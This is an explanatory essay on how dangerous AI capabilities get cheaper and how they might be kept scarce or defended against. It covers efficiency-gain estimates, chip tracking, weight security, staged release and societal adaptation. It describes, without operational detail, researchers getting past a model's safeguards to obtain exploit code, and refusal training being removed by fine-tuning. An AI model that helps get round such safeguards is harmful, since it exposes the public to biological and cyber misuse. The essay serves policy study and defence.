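# Defences against cheap, widely available AI models: biosecurity, cyber defence and safety tools for developers

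## How dangerous AI capabilities become cheap

An artificial intelligence (AI) model is a computer program that gets its abilities mostly from training. In training, a developer runs an enormous number of calculations on text, images or other data to set the values of billions of numbers in the program, called parameters or *weights*. The calculating power this takes is called *compute*. Chips and the staff who know how to use them account for most of the cost, so only a few companies can afford to build a *frontier model*, one of the most capable models at a given time. A few years later, developers can build a model with the same abilities for far less money.

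The falling cost of AI capabilities is good news for uses such as translation and bookkeeping. It is less welcome when a capability could help someone start an epidemic or break into a hospital's computers, because rules that bind a few rich companies do little about the many groups that later obtain comparable models. Some people who study the problem want to keep such models scarce for as long as possible. Others would use the time before they spread to prepare society, for example by checking orders for synthetic DNA and repairing software faster. Still others expect ordinary safeguards and openly available models to provide enough protection.

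### What could go wrong

The gravest worry is biological attack, because a model might help someone make or spread a pathogen when they could not have done so alone. *Uplift* is researchers' term for how much a model improves a person's success at a task compared with working without it. A model that only repeats a textbook provides almost no uplift. Defence against biological attack may also lag badly. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, point out that even a very capable biological model may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent developed with a weaker one.

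In a cyberattack, the model finds flaws in software and writes the code to exploit them. Defenders can use the same skill to look for the flaws first and repair them.

Mass disinformation requires a less capable model, since language models already produce fluent text. Cheap models make it affordable to write a thousand versions of one false story, each tailored to a different kind of reader. Defence has a drawback because, as Pilz and colleagues note, protecting people from manipulation may mean monitoring their private messages.

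AI models can cause harm even when nobody intends it. Many developers now build *agents*, AI models that take actions through software tools over many steps, such as editing files, sending messages or running programs. A small firm that gives an agent its passwords and a badly worded instruction could wreck its own database or someone else's. Pilz and colleagues expect both accidents and misuse to become more likely as more developers acquire capable models, because it becomes harder for so many developers to coordinate.

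### Five ways to get a capable model for less

The simplest way for an AI capability to become cheap is for someone to train a comparable model for less money. Pilz and colleagues give the example of an image classifier, a program that names what is in a photograph. Training one to 93 per cent accuracy on a standard test cost over 1,000 dollars in 2017 and 5 dollars in 2021. Language models also became cheaper to train. OpenAI's GPT-3 took at least 4.6 million dollars of rented computing to train in 2020, and two years later another company, Mosaic, claimed to match it for a tenth of the price.

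A developer can also use *distillation*, which trains a small model to imitate a large model's answers to a great many questions. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an opinion essay from the research group Epoch AI, cites the early example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 per cent of the larger model's abilities for about 3 per cent of the compute used to train the original. Someone still has to pay to train the large model, and distillation alone does not advance the frontier, but neither limit matters much to a person who only wants a dangerous ability that last year's models already had.

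An *open-weight model* is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify, so people can use its capabilities without training a model themselves. Llama 2, which Meta released in July 2023, is one example. Independent researchers can examine such a model, but its developer can no longer control or withdraw it. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that open-weight models have trailed the frontier by a few months to a year.

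Theft does the same without the developer's consent. Pilz and colleagues name competitors, states and major terrorist groups as possible thieves. They would be after the file that holds the model's weights. Barnett (2026), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), estimates in *The Closing Window* that the weights of the top open models take up around one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Barnett adds that a state that had deleted every copy of a model might be unable to prove it to other states.

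The last way is to pay to use a model somebody else owns, or to run a downloaded copy on rented chips. On Barnett's figures, training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 processors, but running it takes only a few. The price of use has fallen quickly, though the rate depends on what is measured. Epoch AI found that the price of matching GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, on a set of PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold a year, while the prices of reaching other milestones fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year. Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of reaching a given score on science, mathematics and programming tests fell 5-fold to 10-fold a year. Part of the gap comes from the unit of measurement. Companies charge by the *token*, a fragment of a word, and newer models often write many more tokens before they answer, so an answer can be expensive even when each token is cheap.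 Gundlach and colleagues priced the whole test, which is closer to what a user pays. A developer that sells access can refuse requests and close accounts, but it cannot control a copy on somebody else's machine in this way.

### Why the best model keeps getting dearer

Meanwhile, training frontier models is becoming more expensive. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) estimated in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* that the cost of training the most compute-intensive models had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016. According to Poleg's chart of Epoch AI's data in *The price of the frontier*, the most expensive training run up to July 2026 cost roughly ten times as much as GPT-4's. Spending on compute and infrastructure, which covers more than training, has also risen at Anthropic, another leading developer. *The finances of AI*, by Epoch AI, reports that the company spent nearly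 10 billion dollars on it in the third quarter of 2026, compared with 433 million in all of 2023.

The cost of a fixed capability can fall while spending on frontier models rises. A *fixed capability* is a set level of ability, such as finding and exploiting a software flaw unaided, and its cost falls after someone first reaches it. The frontier is the best ability available this year. A company that learns to repeat last year's training run for a third of the money has little reason to keep the saving when a rival will spend it on a better model, so it spends the saving too, and usually adds to it. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports that the compute behind frontier language models is growing fivefold a year, on top of any gain in efficiency.

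The price of using models shows the same split. Gundlach and colleagues found that running a frontier model costs 3 to 18 times more each year, even as reaching any given score gets cheaper. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026), a working paper on token prices, found that the price of the cheapest class of models halves about every 1.1 years, while the price of flagship models shows no steady fall.

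### The access effect and the performance effect

Pilz and colleagues turned this into a small formal model. If a developer invests *i* dollars in compute, the price of hardware determines the number of operations *b* the money buys, so *b* = *h*(*i*). The quality of the algorithms determines the performance *p* achieved with those operations, so *p* = *a*(*b*). Performance as a function of investment is therefore *p* = *a*(*h*(*i*)).

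Over time, a dollar buys more compute, and a unit of compute yields more performance. Chips used for AI doubled in operations per dollar about every two years between 2006 and 2021. Between 2012 and 2022, better algorithms halved the compute needed for a given accuracy in image recognition every nine months. These improvements have an *access effect*, in which the investment needed for a given level of performance falls and more people can afford it. They also have a *performance effect*, in which the same investment buys better performance, for rich and poor alike.

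To show who reaches a dangerous capability first, Pilz and colleagues imagine a large investor, a mid-sized company and an individual, none of whom can yet train a model with some "Capability X". When efficiency improves, all three can train better models, but only the large investor's, which was the most capable to begin with, crosses the threshold. The mid-sized company crosses it after another round of improvement, and the individual eventually does too. By then the large investor is well beyond X and may have discovered a more dangerous capability.

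Policymakers can look to the large investors for early warning of dangerous capabilities. They then have some time before those capabilities spread, an interval the policy researcher Helen Toner calls the adaptation buffer. The large investors' better models could also help with defence during and after that interval, at least where defence is possible.

The basic version assumes that budgets stay constant, that everybody benefits equally from new methods, and that people can use only the models they train themselves. Pilz and colleagues say that none of these assumptions is true. The largest budgets grow fastest and leading companies keep their best methods to themselves, which widens the gap between them and everyone else. The gap can close suddenly if a leading model is stolen or released openly. It also closes gradually when there is a ceiling on useful performance. For example, programs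 that read handwritten digits passed 99 per cent accuracy in the early 2000s, and spending more on them now brings almost no advantage. If a dangerous skill has a similar ceiling, the leaders' better models will eventually provide little defence.

Large investors cannot always be relied on for warning, because specialised models can be dangerous at low cost. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about a thousandth of the training compute of GPT-3. Tools of this kind are used in biology, the field where Pilz and colleagues most fear that attackers have the advantage. The developer of a general model may also miss a dangerous ability in testing, in which case the public could find it first.

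### How fast the cost falls

The most important number here is the yearly *efficiency gain*, the factor by which the training compute needed for a fixed capability shrinks in a year. Everyone who has tried to measure it has found rapid progress, but with very wide error bars.

In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) made one of the more careful estimates of how quickly the training compute needed for a given ability falls. They fitted 179 models and 38 benchmarks (standard tests of AI ability) to a single scale. They then modelled ability as *C* = *k* log *F* + *b*, where *F* is training compute, *k* is how much ability rises with the logarithm of compute, and *b* represents the quality of the methods. They estimated *k* from models that differed in size but were trained with the same methods, and the average across three generations of Meta's Llama was 0.168.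 Among frontier models, *b* rose by about 0.297 a year. The logarithm of the compute needed for a given ability therefore falls by 0.297/0.168 each year, which means the compute itself falls to about a sixth.

The weak point is *k*, which is estimated from three families of four models each. The slope from Llama 2 alone gives a fourfold gain and the slope from Llama 3.1 alone gives a twentyfold gain. Ho and colleagues do not know why the Llama 3.1 slope is such an outlier. Their full range runs from 1, which would mean no progress, to 50. When they tracked the models with the best methods instead of the most capable models, the central estimate was ninefold, with a range of 3 to 40.

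Other estimates fall above and below these. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives 2-fold to 6-fold a year. The Epoch AI essay estimates about tenfold, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 50, but says this guess might change from day to day. The highest figures come from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which follows the cheapest model yet to reach each level of ability, a measure close to what a would-be misuser cares about. However, its headline figure of 60 depends on subjective weights for the different levels, and the median across levels is 16. It forecasts about 20 for the following year, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 200.

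It is also unclear who benefits from the efficiency gains. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the progress between 2017 and 2023 to the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and to a better balance between a model's size and the amount of its training data. It finds that both changes bring larger gains at larger scale. In one comparison reported in the Epoch AI essay, a modern transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10^15 operations and 26 times at 3 × 10^16. If that pattern holds, somebody with a small budget gains less than the yearly average suggests. But the experiments were tiny, and the paper extrapolates from them across five orders of magnitude.

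"Several times a year" is about as much as this evidence will bear. It cannot tell 3 from 10.

### What the rates mean in money

That difference matters a good deal once it compounds. If a training run costs 100 million dollars today and efficiency improves by a factor of *g* each year, the same capability will cost 100 million/*g*ᵗ dollars after *t* years, at constant compute prices.

| Yearly gain | After 1 year (dollars) | After 2 years (dollars) | After 4 years (dollars) |
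|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 50 million | 25 million | 6.3 million |
| 3-fold | 33 million | 11 million | 1.2 million |
| 6-fold | 17 million | 2.8 million | 77,000 |
| 10-fold | 10 million | 1 million | 10,000 |

At a threefold annual gain, a small company could afford the run after four years. At a sixfold gain, a private person with savings could pay for it by then. The cost drops below a million dollars after a little over four years at the threefold rate and about two and a half at the sixfold rate. Cheaper chips would speed this up. If operations per dollar keep doubling every two years, every figure in the last column falls by another factor of four.

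Other things slow the fall in costs. The estimates cover only the final training run, leaving out failed experiments, data and salaries. Epoch AI compared the spending of two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, and only one fitted the expectation that followers need fewer experiments than the leaders did. The fastest estimated rates of improvement are also unreliable for long-range forecasts. A fiftyfold yearly gain would cut the cost of the 100 million dollar run to 16 dollars in four years, which is more a reason to doubt the estimate than a forecast.

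The table covers only people who train the model themselves. Once someone has published or stolen the weights, the next user pays only to download them and rent a few processors.

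## The case for keeping dangerous models scarce

A group that wants to start an epidemic has to succeed only once, so defenders have to stop every attempt, in every country. Supporters of scarcity argue that if defenders cannot count on doing this, as few people as possible should have the means to make an attempt.

The chance of a disaster depends heavily on how many people can misuse a dangerous model. Suppose *n* people would misuse such a model if they had one, and each would then have a probability *p* of causing a disaster in a given year. If their attempts are independent, the probability of at least one disaster is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 1 per cent, this is about 10 per cent for ten people, 63 per cent for a hundred and more than 99.9 per cent for a thousand. The figures are invented, and real attackers learn from one another, but any small *p* gives the same pattern.

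Defenders can also lower the total risk by reducing *p*, each attacker's chance of success. While the total risk is small, it is roughly *n* times *p*, so halving *p* helps about as much as halving *n*, the number of attackers. The case for scarcity therefore also depends on the claim that in some fields defenders cannot reduce *p* far enough or soon enough.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

The best-known version of the argument, Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), predates today's AI models. It compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, grey ones bring both benefits and harms, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it. Nobody has drawn a black ball so far, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than caution.

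Bostrom's main example is an imagined history in which anyone could easily make an atomic bomb from glass, metal and a battery. A real bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. In the imagined history, the physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, could not have persuaded his colleagues to keep quiet without telling them why, and telling them would have spread the secret. A ban on nuclear physics would have led the excluded physicists to guess at the reason. In what Bostrom calls the optimistic scenario, governments would eventually have had to confiscate glass and batteries, raid homes and pay informers.

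The vulnerable world hypothesis is that, if technology keeps developing, some set of capabilities will make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features. States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from breaking the law, the world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, and human motives vary so widely that a few people would destroy civilisation even if doing so greatly harmed them. Devastation means harm at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a drop of more than 50 per cent in world economic output lasting over a decade.

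Cheap, dangerous AI would be what Bostrom calls a Type-1 vulnerability, a technology so destructive and so easy to use that the few people willing to cause mass destruction make devastation extremely likely. The more destructive the technology, the less easy it has to be, so a weapon that could kill hundreds of millions would not have to be very easy to make. Bostrom calls the truth of his vulnerable world hypothesis an open question, but thinks it unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

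### Would AI make weapons easy?

The online essay *AI and Cheap Weapons* starts from the premises that AI models will help people design cheap and lethal weapons and that the price of those models will keep falling. If both are true and governments do nothing, the means of mass destruction will spread, a process the essay calls "proliferation by default".

Building a nuclear weapon requires enrichment and heavy industry, however good the advice. But the essay argues that the main barrier to biological weapons and cyberattacks is expertise, which a capable model could supply. Its chief example is Aum Shinrikyo, a wealthy Japanese cult whose attempts at biological weapons failed because its members did not understand what they were working with. The cult's 1995 nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway killed 13 people and injured more than 5,000. According to the essay, better technical help would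 probably have made the cult's weapons far deadlier.

That is a guess about how much a model would help an attacker, based on one cult that acted decades before such models existed. Written advice may not replace practice in a laboratory. The essay's stronger point is that the useful and the dangerous skills are often the same. A model trained to test customers' networks for weaknesses can also find weaknesses for attackers. The essay concludes that governments should start screening and controlling releases of frontier models now, without waiting for more powerful systems.

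*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) makes the fullest case that defenders cannot keep up. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They propose letting any technology with both civilian and military uses spread if it favours defence, and restricting it if it favours attackers and the harm could be catastrophic. They leave open whether to restrict technologies that favour attackers but can do only local harm.

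They put biology in the restricted class because a pathogen copies itself while researchers are looking for a cure. They also include attacks on critical infrastructure, because the software that runs power grids and water systems may go unrepaired for years or decades. Operators may be unable to stop the machinery, the supplier may have gone out of business, or other equipment may depend on the old version. An attacker needs only one flaw that the operators have overlooked.

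Hendrycks and colleagues make an exception for frequently updated software, such as the Chrome browser. Their cyber argument therefore applies mostly to old systems that are hard to repair, and is weaker for phones. The argument is weaker still for disinformation, because a single false story rarely causes a catastrophe and fluent language models are already widely available.

### Tracking the chips

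The nonproliferation plan in *Superintelligence Strategy* is to know where advanced chips are, keep model weights secret, and build safeguards into the models the public can use.

Chips come first because each one has to be manufactured, shipped and installed, which makes them much easier to track than ideas. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to treat them like enriched uranium. Sellers would apply for a licence that named the chips, the buyer and any planned transfer. Companies with a good record could earn exemptions if they reported every resale or move. Inspectors would visit data centres to check the machines against the declared list, and tamper-evident cameras would support monitoring between visits. Inspectors would also verify that old chips had been scrapped, so that nobody could secretly resell them.

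Changes to a chip's *firmware*, the low-level code that controls the hardware, could add further checks. A chip can estimate its position by timing signals from several known landmarks. The estimate is accurate to within tens or hundreds of kilometres, which is usually enough to tell which country the chip is in, and the chip could shut down if it were in the wrong one. Firmware could also make a chip stop working unless it regularly received a fresh cryptographic permit, or let it connect only to approved chips, making it harder for smugglers to assemble a large cluster. The three men want these measures to reduce the number of working chips that reach smugglers' customers, though they do not expect perfect security.

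Supporters of chip controls cite a correlation of over 95 per cent between a model's training compute and its performance on standard tests. This is good evidence that more compute makes better models, but the efficiency gains described earlier mean that any particular ability will need less compute over time. Chip tracking would obstruct a terrorist group that wanted to train its own powerful model, but it would barely hinder a group running a downloaded copy, which needs only a few processors.

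### Guarding the weights

The second pillar is meant to keep such copies from getting out. Much of it is ordinary security practice. Companies would require more than a password to log in, give access to the weights only to staff who need it, and watch for insiders who might leak them. Governments would help companies vet employees and warn them about hackers' methods.

Hendrycks and colleagues want to stop terrorists from stealing model weights, and to stop employees who believe everyone should have the weights from leaking them. They do not think companies can keep out a superpower's spies. Trying would take years and drive away foreign researchers, including the Chinese nationals who make up a double-digit percentage of researchers at most US AI companies. Hendrycks and colleagues accept this gap because they consider terrorists far more likely than states to make biological weapons.

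Advocates of scarcity think publishing dangerous weights could be a far greater threat than theft by a rival power, because anyone can download a published model, while thieves may keep a stolen one to themselves. They therefore suggest an international ban on releasing the weights of models with the abilities of an expert virologist, which conflicts with the case for open models.

### Safeguards in the model

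The third pillar covers models that the public can use but that stay on the developer's servers. Developers train these models to refuse dangerous requests. Separate filters check what the user asks and what the model answers, and "circuit breakers" interrupt the model when its internal activity resembles the processing of weapons-related material. Know-your-customer checks identify users, so the developer can give a virologist help that it withholds from anonymous accounts and can block anyone who tries to misuse the model.

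No single layer of safeguards is reliable, but an attacker has to get through all of them. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, some systems have withstood tens of thousands of attempts before one succeeded. A patient attacker with an automated script could make that many, so this resistance helps mainly when the company can spot the attempts and close the account. Hendrycks and colleagues also want government testers to try to break the safeguards before release, and developers to be partly liable if someone uses a model to cause great harm.

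Most of these layers disappear if the developer publishes the weights. Filters, identity checks and monitoring run on the developer's servers, so a person with a downloaded copy can leave them out. Refusal training remains in the weights, but users can undo it by *fine-tuning* the model, which means training it a little further on new examples. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that this takes little money or effort. It also warns that people can weaken a model's safeguards by accident while adapting it for a harmless purpose, and that standard tests often miss the change. A small developer could unknowingly sell a product that is less safe than the model it started from.

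Researchers have therefore tried to build safeguards into the weights that are hard to remove. One method is to filter dangerous material out of the training data. Refusal training teaches a model not to share knowledge it still has, whereas a model trained on filtered data should lack that knowledge, so an attacker would have to teach it. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), by O'Brien and colleagues, reports that filtering can build tamper-resistant safeguards into open-weight language models. Even when filtering works, a model can still read dangerous information in a document that a user supplies. Filtering can also remove knowledge that honest researchers need.

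*Unlearning* adjusts a finished model's weights to try to erase a subject. *Tamper-resistant training* tries to make safeguards hard to remove, typically by simulating attacks during training and favouring weights that withstand them. With both methods, the developer has to anticipate attacks before release, while the person who downloads the model can go on trying new ones for years. Righetti, Lukosiute and Black (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, warn that coding agents are reducing the skill needed to undo safeguards on open biological models, which makes data filtering increasingly brittle as the only protection. On this evidence, a safeguard inside an open model can make misuse harder but cannot rule it out, and the added difficulty is likely to shrink as coding tools improve.

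### Staged and tiered release in 2026

By mid-2026 developers were already keeping some capabilities scarce. In a *staged release*, a developer gives a new model to a small trusted group first and widens access later. In *tiered access*, different groups get different versions. Anthropic used tiered access on 9 June 2026, when it released two versions of one underlying model. It released Claude Fable 5 to the general public with strong safeguards, and Claude Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, a defensive cybersecurity programme.

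OpenAI staged the release of GPT-5.6 because the White House asked it to limit the model at first to a few government-approved partners, CNN reported (Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*). OpenAI said it did not want this kind of process to become the long-term default. It has since released the model more widely but, according to the trade publication SC Media (2026), reserves the strongest defensive cyber functions for members of a trusted-access programme.

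Özcan and colleagues propose something similar for open weights. A developer would publish a model's weights only if it had credible evidence that it could control the risks, and would otherwise restrict access or withhold the weights. In mid-2025, when they wrote, developers had no common standard for that decision, so one company could publish a model that another would have considered too dangerous to release. Meta had published the weights of its most advanced models without any public assessment against its own safety framework.

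Keeping dangerous models scarce only works if it holds everywhere, which is the same problem that the case for scarcity identifies in other defences. One careless developer, thief or idealistic employee is enough to make a dangerous model widely available.

### The export-control order

In June 2026 the US government made two closed models scarce within hours. On 12 June, three days after the release of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, it ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both for every foreign national. The order applied to foreigners inside the United States as well as abroad, including Anthropic's own foreign employees (Anthropic, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026; Fortune, 2026). Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everybody. Its other models stayed available. The law firm Greenberg Traurig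 described the order as the first known US use of export-control powers of this kind.

The government issued its order after learning of a report from Amazon, whose researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards and had the model identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also produced code that showed how to exploit a flaw. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic replied that this was routine defensive work. It said that less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including its own Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit. Anthropic has an interest in defending its product, but if its tests are right, the order took two products away from their users without making the capability any scarcer.

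Anthropic also complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern, and warned that applying the same standard to every company would essentially halt new releases. But it accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a transparent process set out in law.

The government let a set of US organisations return to Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. Users had both models back the next day. By then Anthropic had worked with the government to train a new *classifier*, a smaller model that detects and blocks dangerous requests. According to Anthropic, it stops the technique described in Amazon's report in over 99 per cent of cases, but also blocks more harmless programming requests than before. The company promised government testers early access to future models that surpass existing ones in areas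 relevant to national security, and said it would report serious ways around its safeguards. The AZB's *Anthropic Export Controls* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department reserved the right to bring back licensing if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

The government could do all this because one company controlled access to both models. It could not have switched off copies that people had already downloaded, as Drew Dennison of the security company Semgrep told SC Media. Srinivas Mukkamala, who runs the security company Securin, said that capabilities spread faster than any system of control can track. Both men sell security products, so they stand to gain from alarm. But Dennison also said that no open-weight model came close to Mythos at turning flaws into working attacks. Restriction was therefore still keeping that ability scarce in July 2026, though Anthropic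 expected many other companies to have comparable models within six to twelve months.

### Controls that reach ever smaller actors

The main objection to scarcity is that it becomes more intrusive each year. To keep a fixed capability out of reach, a government has to control everyone who could train a model that has it, and that group grows as training costs fall.

Suppose that training a dangerous model today takes a cluster of 10,000 processors. Few organisations can afford a cluster that large, so inspectors can find them all. If efficiency improves threefold a year, the same training run will need about 120 of the same processors after four years, and inspectors will have to visit universities and medium-sized firms. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, the run will need about eight, and a government that wants to prevent it will have to know what people are doing with equipment in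 a back office.

Bostrom writes that a general ability to deal with black balls would require real-time surveillance of the whole world, in some cases already in place before anyone invents the technology. He argues that even people who deeply distrust surveillance would presumably accept much more of it if nothing else could prevent the occasional destruction of whole regions. That may be right, but the argument requires high confidence in the threat, and he calls the hypothesis an open question. A government could also use the same system against its critics long before it caught any terrorists.

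He also allows for narrower measures that would give partial protection. For example, a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, instead of every laboratory owning a synthesis machine. This controls something an attacker needs besides the model, so it need not become more intrusive as models get cheaper.

Most defenders of scarcity do not need it to last forever. Hendrycks and colleagues say that nonproliferation is not a permanent solution, but gives governments time to strengthen infrastructure and stockpile protective equipment. Bostrom's account allows for the same idea, because a vulnerability closes once protection becomes good enough and cheap enough. If a dangerous capability would spread in two years and the defences will take five, society is exposed for three years. Delaying the spread by a year removes a third of that exposure, provided that work on the defences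 does not slow down because the danger seems further off. This is a good answer to the objection that scarcity cannot last, but it justifies restrictions only while their burdens are fairly small and somebody is using the time, which is much more modest than permanent control.

Others propose a cap on the amount of compute anyone may use to train a model. Inspectors would then watch the few companies near the frontier instead of the many groups behind them, and nobody would create the next dangerous model for others to steal or copy. Hendrycks and colleagues reject a voluntary halt. They argue that armed forces want the same capabilities that would trigger a halt, and that without a way to verify compliance, each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. This is a serious problem for a pledge, but less serious for a cap backed by inspections and penalties.

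Even an enforced cap would not stop abilities from growing if it stayed fixed, because training methods would keep improving. On Ho and colleagues' central estimate, the cap would have to fall to about a sixth of its previous level each year to offset those improvements. It could fall more slowly if the ban on large training runs also slowed the discovery of better methods. Otherwise, the cap would soon be so low that inspectors would again have to check universities and medium-sized firms.

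## The case for preparing society before the capability spreads

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (April 2025), Helen Toner argues for using the time before a dangerous AI capability spreads to prepare for it. She accepts most of the case for keeping such capabilities scarce, agreeing that advanced AI could make it much easier to release a new pathogen or attack critical infrastructure, that some people would try, and that society could not reliably stop them. But she rejects the conclusion that governments should keep such models out of reach indefinitely, because controls on a fixed capability become more invasive and less effective as its cost falls. She is also unconvinced by supporters of open models who end the argument there, since the threat remains even if nonproliferation fails.

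### The adaptation buffer

The *adaptation buffer* for a dangerous capability is the period between when people can clearly forecast that AI models will soon have it and when it is widely available. Toner thought the buffer for helping novices create known pathogens had already begun when she wrote. She cited OpenAI's safety document for its Deep Research tool, which described the company's models as "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help.

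For cybersecurity, Toner suggests using the buffer to teach infrastructure operators about the attacks they are likely to face, to build the best available models into widely used defensive software, and to plan how the economy would recover from a major attack. For biology, her list includes screening DNA orders, developing vaccines and drugs that work against many pathogens, stockpiling protective equipment and watching for outbreaks. She is not an expert in either field and offers these measures as illustrations, many of which do not involve AI.

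There are two ways to lengthen the buffer. One is to delay its end a little by keeping the newest models private while open equivalents follow months or years later, a common practice that Toner supports. The other is to forecast the capability earlier, for example through trials that measure a model's uplift.

Forecasting a capability earlier reduces society's exposure to it only if work on defences also starts earlier. Suppose forecasters see the capability coming in year *F*, work on defences starts *s* years later and takes *d* years, and the capability is widely available in year *W*. Society is then exposed for *F* + *s* + *d* − *W* years, or not at all if the result is negative. As an invented example, if the forecast comes in 2025, work starts a year later and takes five years, and the capability is widely available in 2028, the exposure lasts three years. Delaying wide availability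 by a year would cut that to two. Forecasting the capability a year earlier would do the same if work also started a year earlier, but if work still started in 2026, the exposure would remain three years.

Toner does not promise that the approach will work. She would be pessimistic about society's chances if several new threats arrived within a few years, together with economic disruption and international turmoil. Even a single threat could be too much if infrastructure operators struggled to change their security practices. Somebody could also discover a technique that suddenly made models already in circulation much better at hacking, which would leave almost no buffer. She also does not claim that adaptation would protect people from an AI takeover, since societies have long experience with the misuse of dangerous tools but none with machines more capable than their makers.

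Her disagreement with supporters of scarcity is smaller than her title suggests. She reads Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang as wanting to prevent access indefinitely, although they also describe nonproliferation as a way to buy time for defences. When she presses other supporters, she often finds that they want to delay open releases by a year or two, which she also wants. She likes some of the same tools for other purposes. She argues that chip controls will not stop someone from running eight processors in a basement, but could limit how many groups can build a cluster of hundreds of thousands. They still disagree mainly about whether governments should put most of their effort into restricting access or building defences.

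### Avoid, defend and remedy

A government that accepts Toner's argument still has to decide which defences to build. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) offers a way to find them. It defines adaptation as reducing the expected harm from an AI capability without changing which capabilities exist or how far they have spread. Tracking chips, guarding weights and training models to refuse requests don't count, because they change the capability or its spread. The distinction comes from climate policy, where countries can cut emissions or adjust to a warmer world.

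Bernardi and colleagues divide the path to harm into five steps. A developer creates a capability, it spreads, someone uses it harmfully, the use causes an initial harm, and that harm has a wider impact. Adaptation works on the last three steps. *Avoidance* makes the harmful use harder or more costly, *defence* makes it less likely to cause the initial harm, and *remedy* limits the wider impact.

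The expected damage is roughly the number of harmful uses, multiplied by the share that cause an initial harm and by the average damage when they do. Halving each of the three would cut the damage to an eighth, so imperfect measures can together provide substantial protection. In a pandemic, though, the remaining eighth would still be an enormous loss. The calculation also assumes that the measures work independently, but an attacker skilled enough to get past one may be good at getting past the others.

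Bernardi and colleagues apply the framework to election manipulation. The harmful use is making synthetic text, audio or video, such as a fake recording of a candidate, to mislead voters. This material may be tailored to each recipient. The initial harm is that voters come to believe something false about the election, such as when or where to vote. The impact may be a result voters did not really want, lasting distrust of elections, or political instability.

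Governments can help avoid the harmful use by making election interference a crime, within the limits of free speech. Social media companies can also require evidence that a person is opening each account, which makes it harder to run thousands of automated ones. Punishment counts as avoidance even though it comes after the offence, because the threat of it deters people. It may do little to deter a campaign run from abroad.

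Defenders assume that a fake is already circulating. Public campaigns can teach voters to examine what they see. *Content provenance* techniques record a photograph's origin and edits so that others can verify genuine pictures. Detection tools can help platforms remove fakes, label them, or attach corrections such as user-written Community Notes.

If voters have already believed an AI-generated fake, only remedies are left. An impartial public investigation can help preserve trust in the result. A government could also rerun the election if there is strong evidence of manipulation. Germany, India, Malawi and Serbia have all rerun votes, though not because of such fakes. A rerun is drastic, and the same people could try to manipulate it too.

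Some of these measures could work against one another. Once people know that convincing fakes exist, a politician can dismiss a genuine recording as fake, an advantage known as the *liar's dividend*. A campaign that warned voters about fakes might therefore reduce the initial harm but add to the wider distrust. Bernardi and colleagues do not claim that any particular measure in their example works. People can use the framework to think of options, but they need evidence to choose among them.

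The paper proposes a three-step cycle for making that choice. The first step is to identify and assess the risks, using information from before a model's training, from tests before its release, and from its use and any incidents afterwards. The second is to look for possible responses and compare their drawbacks, including their effects on beneficial uses. Sometimes the best response still has to be invented, as airbags did. The third is to carry out the chosen responses and check whether they work, which starts the cycle again. Bernardi and colleagues use *resilience* to mean a society's capacity to keep going through this cycle.

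Knowing what to do is often not enough. Bernardi and colleagues point out that governments took decades to act against smoking after its harms were widely understood. Organisations may also lack money or skills, and some measures require countries to cooperate. However, some agencies have acted ahead of a threat, such as the US research agencies DARPA and ARPA-H, which invested in protecting infrastructure because they expected AI tools that find software flaws to spread.

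### Developing protective technology first

The idea of preparing a defence before the threat arrives predates today's AI models. In *Existential Risks* (2002), Bostrom called for *differential technological development*, which means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect people from other technologies. He was concerned with the order in which inventions arrive. In biology, he wanted more work on vaccines, drugs, protective gear, sensors and diagnostic tests, and he wanted to delay the development of biological weapons as much as possible.

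Bostrom sorts technologies by whether they help attackers or defenders more. A technology that helps both equally is neutral for security in his scheme, though he thought it could still be an advantage if responsible countries developed it first. His scheme therefore allows for giving a powerful dual-use model to trusted defenders before anyone else.

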